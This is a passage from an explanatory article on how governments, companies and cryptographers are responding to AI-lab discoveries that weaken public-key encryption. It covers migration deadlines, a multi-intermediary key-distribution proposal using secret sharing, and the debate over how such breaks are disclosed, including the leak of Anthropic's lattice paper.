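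The agencies also haven't said whether the old deadlines are still early enough. The June order mentions only quantum computers. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027, and that Cloudflare, whose chief executive says he was briefed on the discovery, has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. An agency that meets the 2030 deadline exactly would finish more than three years after them. The companies are better equipped to move fast, so the gap doesn't prove that the deadlines are unsafe. But organisations that can move as quickly have good reason to try.

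### Preparing for a world without public-key encryption

If every public-key encryption method failed, leaving us in Minicrypt, strangers would need another way to share keys. Friends could meet in person and scan a code from each other's phones, but this can't work for the whole internet, because a billion users would need half a quintillion keys, one for each pair.

AI Frontiers proposes using trusted intermediaries to distribute keys. An intermediary would give each user a secret key on a physical card, much as a SIM card holds a secret shared with a phone company. When the user visited a website, the intermediary would send both sides a fresh key, encrypted under the keys it already shares with each of them. Browsers might look much the same as they do now.

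However, the intermediary could forge messages as well as read them. It would also be an obvious place to impose identity checks or cut people off. AI Frontiers compares the result to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US proposal for telephone encryption in which the government would hold a key.

Splitting the job among several intermediaries would reduce the danger. For example, the browser could pick a session key and use Shamir's secret sharing to split it into five shares, any three of which can recover it. It would send each share through a different intermediary, and the website would reassemble the key. Two dishonest intermediaries would learn nothing about the key, and the connection would still work if two were offline. If the five were in different countries, no single government could order three of them to cooperate.

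The shares would take only 160 bytes, so the main drawback is weaker privacy. Three intermediaries working together could still read the traffic, whereas today's end-to-end encryption doesn't require users to trust intermediaries in this way. In this simple version, each intermediary would also see which websites every user visited.

AI Frontiers recommends building the system now, because a rushed rollout would probably protect privacy less well. But a government could then require people to use it even if public-key encryption survived. A safer plan would be to agree on the protocol and test it, but leave it switched off. Vought's memo, by contrast, tells US agencies to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols" but doesn't explain why.

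### Who should hear about a break first?

When researchers find a software flaw, they usually tell the developers privately and give them a few months to fix it before publishing. That works badly for a broken encryption algorithm, because replacing one takes years. Publishing the attack would help anyone who had recorded encrypted traffic to read it, but keeping the attack secret leaves users unable to judge which systems to replace first.

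Anthropic's release of the lattice papers in November shows how a partial secret can leak. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’* reports that an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in a workshop's chat channel on 15 November and asked members to share it only with close collaborators. Two weeks of rumours followed. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title, which would have let him prove later that he had known it. He added no random data, so anyone could hash likely titles and compare the results with his, and by the next morning someone had found the right one.

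Critics blamed the silence for the alarm. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. Kostas Chalkias, of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, said security teams had lost sleep and spent money on contingency plans for nothing. The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the result had never needed to be handled confidentially. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of CIRG, called Anthropic "kind of lackadaisical" about timing and thought it "kind of dumb" that his own group had put up a website before it had anything to publish.

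Zvi defends the company, arguing that it needed time to decide what to do and that people were wrong to conclude from one harmless paper that the laboratories had found nothing serious. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting. She notes that cryptographers already plan for algorithms to fail.

The critics have the stronger argument about November. The attack was unusable, so no one needed time to install a defence before it was published. Anthropic could have said early on that the result affected no system in use, which would have ended most of the panic without revealing details of the attack.

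The elliptic-curve case, if that is what the second set of findings concerns, is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the findings to the government privately, restricted access to them, and are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. James Lyne, head of the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, told CNN that this is how disclosure should work. But not naming the algorithm has limited benefits when the keys Chrome rejects give outsiders a strong clue. The secrecy also favours the organisations that the government and the companies chose to brief. Mozilla had to plan its changes to Firefox without seeing the findings.

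Keeping a break secret also requires trusting whoever knows about it. AI Frontiers warned in September that a government might swear a laboratory to secrecy and use the break for surveillance, as intelligence agencies have done with earlier breaks. Bill Wright, of the data-storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the US government needs a formal process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses found with AI. Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing hours before the lattice papers appeared. CIRG has asked laboratories to report how hard they tried to break each system, including those that resisted attack, because people choosing a replacement need to know what has survived.
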